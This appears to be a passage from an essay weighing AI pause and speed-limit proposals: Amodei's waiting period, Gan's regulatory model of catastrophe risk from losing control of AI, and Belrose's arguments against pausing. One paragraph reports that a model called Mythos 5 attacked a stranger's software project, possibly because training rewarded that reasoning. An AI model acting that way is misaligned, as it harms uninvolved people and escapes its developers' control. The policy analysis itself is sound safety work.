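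Amodei suggests, as one form of speed limit, a waiting period before a developer can use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is the kind of acceleration the waiting period is meant to slow.

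A waiting period limits how many times a year one generation of models can help to build the next, however fast the work becomes. A wait of 14 days allows at most 26 generations a year, 60 days allows six, and 90 days allows four. The waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation can be than the last. The fifth principle would limit that, but Amodei has given no figure for it.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. If self-improving AI goes through six more generations before reaching a critical level, as he supposes, 14 days per generation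 would gain 12 weeks, while 90 days per generation would gain nearly a year and a half.

A fixed pace will be too slow if alignment is easy and too fast if it is hard. Its defenders can reply that the parties could accept a modest delay now and that legislators could lengthen it later. The legislators would first have to pass a law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but one political scientist told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

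### What a regulator could guarantee

The safety gained from a delay depends on what researchers achieve in the extra time. Gan, an economist, asks what a regulator can promise when it doesn't know how productive safety research will be.

The regulator in Gan's model wants to promise two things. The first is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means people irreversibly losing control of AI. In the main example, the ceiling is just under 5 percent a month for three frontier companies combined. The second is that no stage of development will come more than a year late, because a rival could catch up in about that time.

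Most of the example's numbers come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, and there is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Without any safety research, just having the final model in operation would carry a monthly risk 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
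2. If a lab devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. The whole task would take at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.
4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

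This is a bare minimum, because it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan also describes a plan that would work in practice if productivity were at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The lab does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the delayed schedule takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

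| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (fitted value = 1) | Can it promise both? | Five-year value that customers lose | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The 13 percent loss would be harder to bear than it looks, because customers would get no service for the first 30 months. A company would need very patient investors or a government to pay its bills.

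The ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. Monthly risk just under the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. Gan's plan does much better because its monthly risk stays well below the ceiling until near the end. Enforcing a ceiling would require someone to measure the monthly risk, so the parties would again be arguing about evidence.

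Rules that fix how a lab uses its computing power avoid that argument, but nobody can promise how much safer they will make anyone. Gan tested several such rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. A rule that reserved at least 25 percent of computing power for safety research reduced the chance of catastrophe every time, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of a rule that made labs use older models for AI research ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Slowing down can raise the risk because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models, which brings no benefit if safety research achieves nothing.

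Amodei's waiting period is a short version of the older-models rule. Its 14-day lag would probably have a much smaller effect, in either direction, than Gan's 21-month lag. The comparison suggests that legislators who want a fixed rule should at least require labs to use the extra time for safety work. This may be hard to enforce, since much research makes models both safer and more capable.

The model has important limits because it assumes that labs obey the rule and represents the rival only by the one-year deadline. Forecasters also disagree widely about the 75 percent figure, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The model's more useful result is that the regulator's promise depends on a quantity researchers could study. Two labs that disagree about how hard alignment is could still work together to measure how quickly safety research reduces bad behaviour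 and whether the gains carry over to the next model.

### The case against pausing

Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Belrose argues that people make complicated systems safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would stop alignment researchers from doing this with anything stronger than GPT-4, the best model of the time. Belrose points out that these researchers had no general-purpose models before 2020, and argues that the theories they produced then turned out to be mostly useless or misleading.

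The AI incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, since studying GPT-4 could not have shown AISI why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. But they weaken another part. Belrose expected training to remove bad motives reliably, because it can adjust every part of a network and would almost surely make a secret plan less likely. However, training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, and AISI's researchers suspect that it rewarded the reasoning behind that attack.

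The argument from feedback is also weaker against a pause that begins only when a trigger is met, because researchers could spend the pause studying the model that triggered it. Even an immediate halt would now leave them with models far stronger than GPT-4.

Belrose's second argument is that if governments lifted a pause all at once, AI could suddenly become much more capable, leaving people little time to notice and fix mistakes. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles about every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause but only about 15 percent during a six-month one. Companies also buy more chips every year, and if they kept buying during the pause, the jump at the end could be much larger.

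Gan's model produces a different result for an early pause. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, because the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. The result assumes that an advance in capability is equally dangerous however quickly a lab makes it. Belrose thinks sudden advances account for almost all the danger. If so, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit of the pause. But Belrose would then have reason to favor a waiting period between model generations, which gives people time to correct each model before the next one arrives.

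Belrose also thinks that any realistic pause would leave out some countries. The least cautious researchers would move there or work for them remotely, illegal labs would appear, and hardware would get cheaper each year, making the pause harder to enforce. Belrose fears that the power needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some of this risk, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. A treaty with narrow powers and two rival governments watching each other seems less likely to lead to tyranny than Belrose fears, though keeping those powers narrow for decades would be hard.

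In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He describes the benefits most personally, writing in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any long pause.

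The first of these reasons counts only against a unilateral pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That doesn't count against a verified pause that China joined, and Amodei now says he would support one. A pause would also delay the benefits rather than eliminate them, though they would come too late for some people. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on his belief that developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's strategy would make no sense without it. Amodei also heads a company that sold shares to the public in November and would lose a great deal in a long pause. He may still be right, but someone who doubts that alignment is easy enough for careful companies to manage has no reason to accept his conclusion.
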